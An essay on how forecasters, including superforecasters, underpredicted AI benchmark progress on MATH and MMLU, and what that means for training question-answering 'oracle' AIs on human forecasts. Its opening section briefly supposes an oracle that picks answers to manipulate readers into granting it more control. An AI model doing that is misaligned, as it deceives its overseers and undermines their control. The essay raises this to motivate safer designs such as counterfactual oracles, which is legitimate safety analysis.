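# Superforecasters' underprediction of AI progress and what it means for training oracles on human forecasts

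## Oracles, forecasts and the labels used to train them

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Its answer is often a probability, such as a 20% chance that an event happens by a given date. The natural training data for an oracle is past questions paired with what turned out to be true. For example, the question "Will the Italian prime minister leave office before January?" can be added to the training data in January, once the outcome is known. Forecasters call that moment the question's resolution.

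Many of the questions people would most like to ask an oracle, such as whether AI will cause a global catastrophe this century, do not resolve soon enough to be useful. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve rigorously, and by then it may be too late to act on the answers. Other questions never resolve, because human extinction would leave no one to record a "yes" or because the question is about how the century would have gone under a policy that governments did not adopt.

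Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by training the oracle on forecasts from people with excellent records and treating those forecasts as the correct answers. How well this works depends on how accurate those people are on the questions being asked, and there are reasons to worry about their accuracy on AI.

### Why build an AI that only answers

Oracles are attractive because they could be safer than AI agents, which have many ways to do damage if they can send messages, run programs or move money. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe an oracle as an attempt to limit these risks by isolating the system so that it affects the world only through its answers. A very capable oracle with goals of its own could still choose answers for their effect on the reader, such as ones that lead its operators to give it more control. *Alignment of Language Agents*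 (2021) cites a 2012 study, which similarly concluded that oracles might be safer than unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

The remedy that Armstrong and O'Rourke propose, the "counterfactual oracle", shows how much such designs can depend on questions being resolved. Usually the system answers and shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read the answer. In rare, randomly chosen cases, nobody ever reads it. Instead, an automatic process stores the answer, waits for the event, and sets a reward according to how close the answer was. The system therefore gains nothing by manipulating readers, and only accuracy affects its reward. But the automatic process needs an outcome to compare with the answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, the design yields useful information only if somebody tests the treatment in the unread cases. If the question is about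 2060, the process can't set the reward until then.

They also trained a toy version, a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 when the network publicly forecast 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones, because training had rewarded it only for predicting what happens when nobody reads the forecast. Other oracles also learn whatever quantity supplies the training signal, even if their users want a different one.

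A prominent current proposal is Scientist AI, from the research organisation LawZero. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that estimates the probability of statements given a fixed body of data. Its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers, so they argue that it is very unlikely to develop goals. Most text enters the data as a record that someone made a claim, which keeps claims separate from facts. A published forecast would therefore count as evidence about the world and the forecaster rather than as the correct answer.

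Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest when the effects of its answers play no part in choosing them. An honest predictor can still be mistaken if it has too little data or a poor starting point, and their safety argument does not cover harm from such mistakes. These mistakes matter here because an honest predictor with inaccurate probabilities gives people bad advice, and *Latent Coherence* (2026) counts Scientist AI among many safety proposals that rest on calibrated probability judgment.

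### How to score a forecast

A single outcome can rarely prove a probability wrong. When a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, about three in ten of those days should still be dry. One check is calibration, which is whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

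The Brier score takes account of both things. For a yes-or-no question it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. (Some studies add the matching term for the "no" side, which doubles the score and gives a scale from 0 to 2.)

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, she scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not, so she expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Retreating to 50% also gives 0.25. In general, someone who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a score of

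*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The only part she controls is (*p* − *q*)², which is zero when she reports what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Many reasonable-looking rules lack it, including one that penalizes the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected penalty under that rule is 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 1, so the rule rewards her for claiming certainty.

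The Brier score can also be used to train language models. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes work that uses the negative of a model's Brier score as its reward, so training pushes the model toward probabilities that score well.

The Brier score distinguishes poorly between forecasts of rare events, and many questions about catastrophe concern such events. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, a difference too small to detect with any realistic number of questions. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It separates the two forecasts better (penalties of about 4.6 and 6.9), but only if the event occurs.

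### Superforecasters and their record

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had spent years collecting about 29,000 predictions from 284 domain experts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. In 2011 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a four-year tournament to find out how much better people could do. The tournament produced millions of forecasts, which IARPA later released to the public (IARPA, 2017).

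Five university groups competed, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) explains how the project identified its best forecasters. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, who gave probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. They could revise their forecasts as often as they liked until the question closed. At the end of the year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, the top 2%, in five teams of twelve and called them superforecasters.

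*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters' scores did not slide back toward the average in either of two consecutive years, which suggests that they had not merely been lucky. In the first week of a question, they averaged 0.25 on the 0-to-2 Brier scale, where lower is better, against 0.38 to 0.46 for the other groups. In the last week, they averaged 0.07, against 0.16 to 0.26. It is harder to say how much of this was individual talent, because the superforecasters also had each other to work with and a flattering title to live up to. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how the same people would have done without the title.

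Superforecasters still have an impressive record. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the average gap between their probabilities and how often the events happened was 0.01. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than ordinary forecasters were about events 100 days away.

The questions behind that record concerned such things as oil prices, naval clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Zimbabwe. In the first two years they stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers write in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournament used events its question writers judged to be between 10% and 90% likely, because questions that are far too easy or far too hard do not separate good forecasters from bad ones. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the project's average Brier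 scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. But Tetlock, Lu and Mellers expect the benefit of the project's methods to fall toward zero as events get rarer, and they say nobody had tested how rare events must be before it disappears.

Distance in time also limits forecasting. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Tetlock finds no evidence that anyone can forecast politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", and says that expert accuracy in his earlier research declined toward chance at five years. AI Impacts also cautions that the results may not carry over to technological progress. A question about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 falls outside the superforecasters' record in all these respects.

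### Forecasts in place of answers

In machine learning, a label is the answer attached to a training example. A forecast used in place of an answer nobody has yet is a proxy label. Forecasts can have advantages as labels even when the real answer is available. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question from December 2023, which asked whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from orbit by June 2024. It did so in March, so the outcome label is 1. But a sensible person in December would not have been certain, and a model trained for long enough on outcomes alone may drift toward extreme answers near 0% or 100%. The price on a prediction market, where people bet on events, is probably closer to the probability the model should learn. Lee and colleagues argue that a crowd forecast like this is the better label when few similar events exist, and that outcomes are better when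 there are many, because the luck in them averages out. They also warn that a model trained only on market forecasts will have difficulty outperforming the market.

A question that resolves in 2100 has no outcome to train on yet, so a forecast is the only label available. Karger and colleagues propose a related approach for human tournaments, which is to score forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments. They call this a silver standard, with real outcomes as the gold standard, and want to judge its credibility partly by how well it predicts real outcomes where those exist. That seems a fair test for forecasts used as training labels too. Applying it to AI requires questions about AI progress that have already resolved. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models, are a convenient source of such questions.

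MATH is one of the two benchmarks that matter most here. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, each with one final answer that a program can check. In a typical problem, the solver must count the different pairs of marbles that Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones (the answer is seven). Models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a university student who disliked mathematics scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The researchers extrapolated from the effect of model size and calculated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reach 40%. The largest model they tested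 had 175 billion, which is less than 10¹². They concluded that real progress would take new algorithms.

MMLU is broader. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. One of the easier questions is how many numbers are in the list of whole numbers from 25 to 100, and the choices are 75, 76, 22 and 23. Random guessing gets 25% on average. GPT-3, then the strongest model tested without special training, got 43.9%, and the researchers estimated that experts would get about 89.8%.

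Both tests are now saturated, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines as the top models scoring near the ceiling and no longer differing by more than chance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* places frontier systems at or above the human baseline on MMLU. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several frontier models score above 90% on MMLU and describes a similar pattern on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score for either MMLU or MATH-500.

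These questions have answers, so the forecasts can be checked against them. In several exercises, most notably the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, skilled forecasters gave low probabilities to AI progress that then happened. If this was more than bad luck on a few related questions, and good forecasters generally underestimate AI progress, then an oracle trained to agree with them would score best by repeating their mistake, even if it could detect it. More labels would not help, because an error that most forecasters share does not average out. The questions about AI risk that people most want answered may never resolve, so the error in those forecasts might never be exposed.

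## The Hypermind contest on MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had helped create both MATH and MMLU, commissioned forecasts of how quickly AI systems would improve on them. *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, an August 2021 post on his blog, Bounded Regret, describes six questions, four about AI capabilities and two about geopolitics. The forecasters answered on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate predictions. For each capability question, they predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on one benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

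The other two benchmarks tested computer vision. Something Something v2 measures whether a system can identify the action in a short video clip. The other used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and measured how often a system still recognises pictures subtly altered to fool it. Researchers call this adversarial robustness, and Steinhardt counted it as a safety property rather than a capability.

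### How the contest worked

Each question had $5,000 in prizes, for a total of $30,000, and the prize money rose from $3,000 for the 2022 round to $12,000 for the 2025 round. Steinhardt calculated that with 60 to 70 people sharing each pool, the average forecaster would earn about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each year's forecast. Forecasting sites like this usually pay by a proper scoring rule, but in this contest one person's winnings reduced everyone else's, so forecasters had no incentive to share their reasoning.

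Forecasters entered a probability distribution over possible scores rather than a single number, which makes it possible to check both how far the median was from the result and whether the result fell within the range they considered plausible.

Hypermind's interface limited the width of some distributions and did not let forecasters combine several curves into one. Someone who thought a score would probably rise slowly to 12%, but had a small chance of jumping to 40%, had no good way to enter that belief. Labels collected this way can imply more confidence than the forecasters had, and an oracle trained on them would learn the extra confidence.

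It is also unclear how good these forecasters were. The contest seems to have been open to anyone, so it is better evidence about paid crowds than about superforecasters, although a 2023 essay on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence called the participants superforecasters.

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The crowd's median forecasts were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, which looked bold at the time. Steinhardt had expected slower progress and was not sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%, but he assumed the forecasters were right. Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster who entered the contest, thought the crowd was too optimistic on every question about the speed of progress and that Steinhardt was deferring to it too much.

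### The first year's results

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Best result by 30 June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Video recognition improved slightly more than the crowd expected, and robustness improved less. Both results were within the range that forecasters had considered possible. The MATH and MMLU results were far out in the tails of the forecasts, outside the crowd's 90% intervals. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% on MATH.

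If the four intervals had been well calibrated and the four results independent, two or more misses would happen about 5% of the time. But the results were not independent, because better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU. A single burst of progress could have caused both misses.

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) explain that they took a model trained on ordinary text and trained it further on technical material. Minerva used no calculator or other external tool. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) credits Minerva's gains largely to two techniques. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The other technique is to have the model attempt each problem many times and select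 among the answers, for example by taking the most common one.

The largest Minerva model had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that size alone would not be enough for MATH, but the new methods arrived within a year and a half.

Google released Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. The best earlier score was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have slightly overpredicted progress on MATH. Because the result depended on a single day's timing, this question alone deserves little weight.

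The rest of the evidence does not depend on that day. The crowd's median forecast for June 2025 was 52%, and Minerva nearly reached it three years early. Chinchilla, the DeepMind model that held the MMLU record of 67.5%, had come out three months before the deadline.

### Were the forecasters careless?

Steinhardt worried that the contest had made forecasters look worse than they were. Perhaps $20 a question was too little to make them try hard, or the cap on widths had made their ranges too narrow. The best forecasters might not have entered, or those who did might have struggled with a subject so far from geopolitics.

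He therefore looked at forecasters with stronger credentials. Lifland ranked first on the leaderboard of INFER, another forecasting platform, and had published his contest entries. His MATH forecast was lower than the crowd's, so the result of 50.3% was even more of an outlier for him. His forecast on that question was not as wide as the interface allowed. With a more flexible interface, he would probably have given more weight to high scores, but he was 90% sure the result would still have been above his 95th percentile, the score he would have given AI only a 5% chance of beating.

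The cap may have mattered more on MMLU. Lifland estimated a 40% chance that the result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if the interface had let him draw a wider one, and he thought the same might be true of the crowd. Despite two bad misses, he finished 70th of 146 forecasters in the 2022 round, slightly above average.

Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The group used a different tool, Elicit, which put no limits on the shape of the distribution. An AI system scored 50.3% in 2022, which was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026, so they had seen roughly a one-in-four chance of a higher score by then. Steinhardt had not asked them for a 2022 forecast, but 50.3% would presumably have been much further into its tail.

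The Samotsvety forecast is the best evidence that the problem was not just carelessness, because neither low pay nor a bad interface can explain it. General skepticism about AI progress is also a poor explanation, because Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, describes Samotsvety, his own group, as relatively bullish about AI transforming the world. However, Lifland also belonged to Samotsvety, so his forecast and the group's are not fully independent.

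Owain Evans, an AI researcher, suggested that forecasters might have done better by looking at how quickly scores had risen on other benchmarks just after their release. On LAMBADA, which asks a model to supply the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Few people had tried to do well on MATH when the contest opened, so Evans thought forecasters should have put the chance of even an 80% score above 5%. He acknowledged that this was easy to say afterwards.

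Steinhardt concluded that the progress had been surprising. His talk later that year, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), covered what people should and shouldn't take away from the result. He later granted that these forecasters did not seem very good at AI questions, or else had not tried very hard, but said the progress had also surprised the stronger, AI-focused forecasters he had hired.

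He also argued that machine learning researchers would have done even worse. His evidence was thin, because hardly any of them had recorded predictions. He had expected less progress than the crowd, and he believed most of his colleagues expected less than he did. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what models could do.

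The surprise changed some forecasts. Lifland moved his median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, eight years before his revised date.

### The second year

Steinhardt challenged other researchers to register forecasts for June 2023, and he published his own on 17 July 2022. His research group had spent about an hour on them.

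The best score on MATH had been rising by about 2.9 percentage points a month, and another year at that rate would take it from 50.3% to 85.1%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an initial jump, so Steinhardt guessed that the score would rise at 60% of its earlier pace, which gives 71%.

The group also listed improvements that other researchers could still make, such as training on more mathematical text and choosing better among a model's attempts. They could easily imagine these adding more than 14 points, and thought a gain of more than 21 was fairly plausible. They put the chance of no significant progress at about 12%, based on how often laboratories had published relevant models. Steinhardt then adjusted his forecast slightly upward, toward the forecasts on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), the same question on a public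 forecasting site. The median there was 74%, while Hypermind's was 64.1%.

Steinhardt noticed that a model combining the strengths of two existing models would beat the MMLU record. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but it scored only 54.9% on the 19 of 57 subjects that cover science and mathematics, where Minerva scored 75%. Matching Minerva on those subjects would add about 20.1 × 19/57 = 6.7 points to Chinchilla's score, bringing it to 74.2%. Other likely improvements would raise that to about 79%, and adding the recent trend instead would raise it to 85%. He leaned toward a median of 83%. Hypermind's median was 72.5%, below the 74.2% he calculated for the combined model.

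On 30 June 2023 the best eligible score on MATH was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to write out solutions step by step. GPT-4 itself held the MMLU record with 86.4%. These results were at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. Both results are comfortably within the range a well-calibrated forecaster would expect, although two are too few to show that a forecaster is well calibrated.

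Hypermind did well on MATH. Its median for 2023 had risen from 21% to 64.1% after Minerva, the result was inside its range, and Steinhardt judged that its narrower distribution had beaten his own. On MMLU, the result was far outside Hypermind's range for the second year running, even though the forecasters could revise their answers until 14 August, four weeks after Steinhardt had publicly called their MMLU median too low.

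It is not clear why Hypermind's forecasters did so badly on MMLU. One participant thought they were less informed than forecasters elsewhere, and that a chart of current scores had anchored them to low numbers. He also wondered whether the 2023 figures included forecasts from 2021 that people had never updated. If so, part of the error came from how Hypermind combined the forecasts rather than from what its forecasters believed in 2022.

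The MATH result also depended on the rules. The OpenAI researchers gained roughly another 10 points by using a second model to pick the best of many attempts, but this gain did not count because they had trained that model on data the rules did not allow. If it had counted, the result would have been near 80%, and both Steinhardt and Metaculus would have underpredicted progress on MATH instead of slightly overpredicting it.

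### Why the experts looked better this time

Steinhardt ranked five sets of forecasts. He put Metaculus first, slightly ahead of his own forecasts, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters, and Hypermind. The XPT had collected its forecasts in the second half of 2022.

The XPT's questions were about 2024 rather than 2023, so Steinhardt could not yet score its forecasts against outcomes. He compared them instead with Metaculus's August 2023 forecasts for 2024, because those drew on an extra year of information. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the XPT superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. The superforecasters had in effect put both chances at 5%. For the experts' 95th percentiles, Metaculus gave 15% on MATH and 30% on MMLU, so the experts were also overconfident, but less so than the superforecasters.

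Steinhardt used a crowd forecast as a proxy label, and it turned out to be a good one. Metaculus's medians for 2024 were 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU, and the scores a year later were 87.9% and 90.0% by an unofficial count. An oracle trained on those labels would have learned nearly the right answers, while one trained on Hypermind's 2021 forecasts would have learned to predict about 31% on MATH in 2024. The Metaculus forecasters, however, were looking less than a year ahead, after Minerva and GPT-4 had already appeared.

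The ranking contradicted Steinhardt's impression from 2022 that experts underpredicted progress even more than generalist forecasters did. He thought selection might be one reason, since experts who choose to register forecasts are probably more likely to be right. He also attributed some of the difference to effort, because his earlier impression came from informal hallway conversations, while the XPT asked experts for careful numbers and offered them a small financial reward for accuracy.

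The experts may also have heard about Minerva sooner. It came out close to the deadline for the XPT's first round of forecasts, and the superforecasters did not anticipate it in their initial answers on MATH. Hearing such news sooner would not necessarily make experts better at predicting what happens several years later.

### The 2024 and 2025 forecasts

*Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, an essay published in August 2024, gives an unofficial count for that year. It puts the best MATH score at 87.9%, compared with about 32% in Hypermind's 2021 forecast, and the best MMLU score at 90.0%, compared with 68%. The MATH score came from GPT-4 Turbo working inside a larger problem-solving system, which may not have met the contest's rules. The MATH forecast would still be far too low without that score, because the eligible 2023 score of 69.6% was already more than twice the forecast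 for 2024.

A separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (Barnett, 2021), resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. Hypermind's crowd had given a median forecast of 52% for a date six months later.

Metaculus's forecasters did much better over a similar period, but they started after Minerva. In July 2022 their medians for 2024 were 83% on MATH and 88% on MMLU, five and two points below the scores in the unofficial count. They also had less room to be wrong, since a score can only double from 50% but can grow fourteenfold from 7%.

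The crowd instead overestimated progress on both vision benchmarks. The essay reports scores of 73.7% on robustness, where the crowd had forecast 81%, and 77.5% on video recognition, where it had forecast 83%. Its author suggests that developers may have shifted their attention from vision to language models after 2021. If an oracle's developers had raised every forecast of AI progress to correct the crowd's labels, they would have improved the labels for MATH and MMLU but made the ones for vision worse.

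## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its first results

The Hypermind contest showed that a paid crowd could badly underpredict AI progress, but few of its forecasters had known track records and none of its questions were about catastrophe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, filled both gaps. Superforecasters and experts predicted near-term developments such as benchmark scores and estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war or other threats would kill much or all of humanity by 2100. The same people therefore made some forecasts that we can now check and others that an oracle's developers would have to trust without being able to check.

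### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate change and 15 in long-run risks generally. Some accounts swap the totals for superforecasters and experts, but these specialties add up to 80.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the forecasts to weigh the benefits of science against its dangers, counts 59 questions. The institute counts 172, presumably because it counts each date separately for the many questions that covered several dates. All participants had to answer the core questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Some answered all of them.

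Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
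3. The organizers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and asked for another revision.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage and together wrote more than five million words. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

The institute wanted to reward accuracy, which is hard to do for a question about 2100. For the shorter-run questions, it set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. For the longer-run ones, it paid participants for predicting what others would say, and it also offered money for persuasive explanations. But the risk estimates it mainly reported were the participants' own beliefs, which earned them nothing. If developers trained an oracle on those estimates, the labels on the most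 important questions would be the ones that forecasters had the least financial reason to get right.

### What the two groups believed about AI risk

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. It counted any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive as extinction. The organizers spent about six months on definitions like these, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from public annoyance to the end of humanity.

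| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Natural events, such as asteroids, cause extinction | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The figures for AI and nuclear weapons compare superforecasters with experts in each field. The AI experts' estimates were about eight times as high as the superforecasters' for extinction and nearly six times as high for catastrophe. An oracle trained to agree with the AI experts would give very different advice from one trained to agree with the superforecasters.

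Experts and superforecasters agreed on the risk of natural extinction, which suggests that the experts were not simply exaggerating every rare danger, as Karger had thought they might be. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids using millions of years of evidence, and the two groups disagreed about risks that have no comparable record.

Participants who worried about AI expected faster progress, doubted that developers could give AI systems human values, and thought people would keep deploying more powerful systems anyway. Skeptics expected progress to slow. Some also argued that an AI would find it hard to kill almost everyone, since many people live in remote places that it would have little reason to search. One superforecaster later recalled that many of the others saw recent AI progress as more of the hype that had led to disappointment before. That is a reasonable inference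 from decades of missed predictions, but a forecaster who relies on it will be slow to notice when such predictions start coming true.

According to the institute's 2023 announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds despite months of argument, even among the most active participants.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already thought, and did so more freely when no outcome was likely to embarrass them soon. The result would be puzzling if they had carefully weighed all the evidence. The strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

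This evidence is about the worried participants, but the skeptics had no more reason than they did to fear being embarrassed by a forecast for 2100. If the explanation is right, forecasts are least disciplined on the questions where an oracle would need them most, because forecasters get no feedback on those questions.

The institute later brought together 22 people with more extreme views. The concerned group put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject but barely converged. The researchers also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. The best question would, in expectation, close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

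Despite their different headline forecasts, the two groups were closer on other questions. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant work, and the concerned group gave 88%. Over the next 1,000 years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous.

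The XPT superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk seem to have depended partly on their expecting slow progress. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labor, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Only some participants answered, and the survey defined extinction less carefully than the tournament had. Still, the results suggest that correcting the superforecasters' views on the speed of AI progress would raise their risk estimates several times over, but not to the experts' level.

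A more basic reason to distrust such small probabilities is that, as Karger acknowledges, researchers do not yet know how best to elicit forecasts of rare events. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds and gave examples in that form.

An institute employee, commenting on the announcement, guessed that the tournament's participants would have been less affected than the public, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would be larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters. Developers would want to know how much the answers change with the format of the question before training an oracle on forecasts like these.

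### Who took part, and how hard they tried

Critics have questioned the choice of experts and participants' effort. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample. The institute contacted laboratories, universities and think tanks, asked people to pass the invitation on, and received about 500 applications. Its assistants then judged who counted as an expert. Those who took part were willing to spend four months debating existential risks online, and they may not think like their colleagues.

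About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists consider AI a leading threat to humanity, so this could have raised the experts' risk estimates. It also limits what we can learn from the experts' benchmark forecasts, since randomly chosen AI researchers might have paid less attention to the trends and done worse.

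One commenter on the announcement thought personality mattered too. Forecasting tournaments are a normal hobby for superforecasters, but an expert who joins one is doing something unusual and may be more open to unusual ideas generally. As evidence, the commenter cited the dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Karger agrees that dropout was a big problem for measuring persuasion, because people who have left can't report a change of mind, but he is less worried about its effect on the overall estimates.

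Participants also had complaints. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, often waited more than a week for a reply, and never felt much connection with a team of "mostly anonymous usernames". Others recalled logically inconsistent answers, such as a higher probability that an event would happen by 2030 than by 2050. At least one participant claimed to have been mistakenly counted as a superforecaster.

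Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, told Rodriguez and Harris that some were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He said that critics can always ask for more effort, but that the XPT got more effort from experts and superforecasters than any earlier study of these subjects. He also sees no sign that more time would have produced agreement, given how little the later group of 22 converged.

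That is a good explanation of why people failed to agree. More careful work might still have made the forecasts more accurate, since participants had to divide their attention among dozens of questions on unrelated subjects.

### The AI forecasts meet their outcomes

In September 2025 the institute scored the first questions to resolve, 38 of the 172. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results:

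| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

QuALITY tests a model's reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about long passages. The last result refers to the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math competition for high-school students.

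The percentages for the benchmarks are presumably the chance that participants gave to a score at least as high as the one achieved, since the chance of any exact score is tiny. For these questions, participants entered five points of a distribution, from a score they thought AI had a 95% chance of beating to one they thought it had a 5% chance of beating. If a forecaster gave a 25% chance of a score above 80 and a 5% chance of a score above 90, and the actual score was 85, a straight line between the two points gives about 15%.

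On this reading, the MATH result fell at about the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' expectations, the MMLU result at the 93rd and the QuALITY result at the 80th. All three were high but inside a 90% interval, which runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Hypermind's crowd did worse in its first year, when the MATH and MMLU results fell outside its 90% intervals. But the XPT participants had an easier task, because Minerva's jump on MATH came during the tournament.

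The experts forecast the benchmarks fairly well. Results should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's median about half the time, and the QuALITY score was at about the 57th percentile of the experts' expectations. The other two benchmark results were between the 75th and 79th percentiles. If every forecast used as a training label had been off by only this much, the resulting oracle would have been somewhat too cautious about AI progress but still useful.

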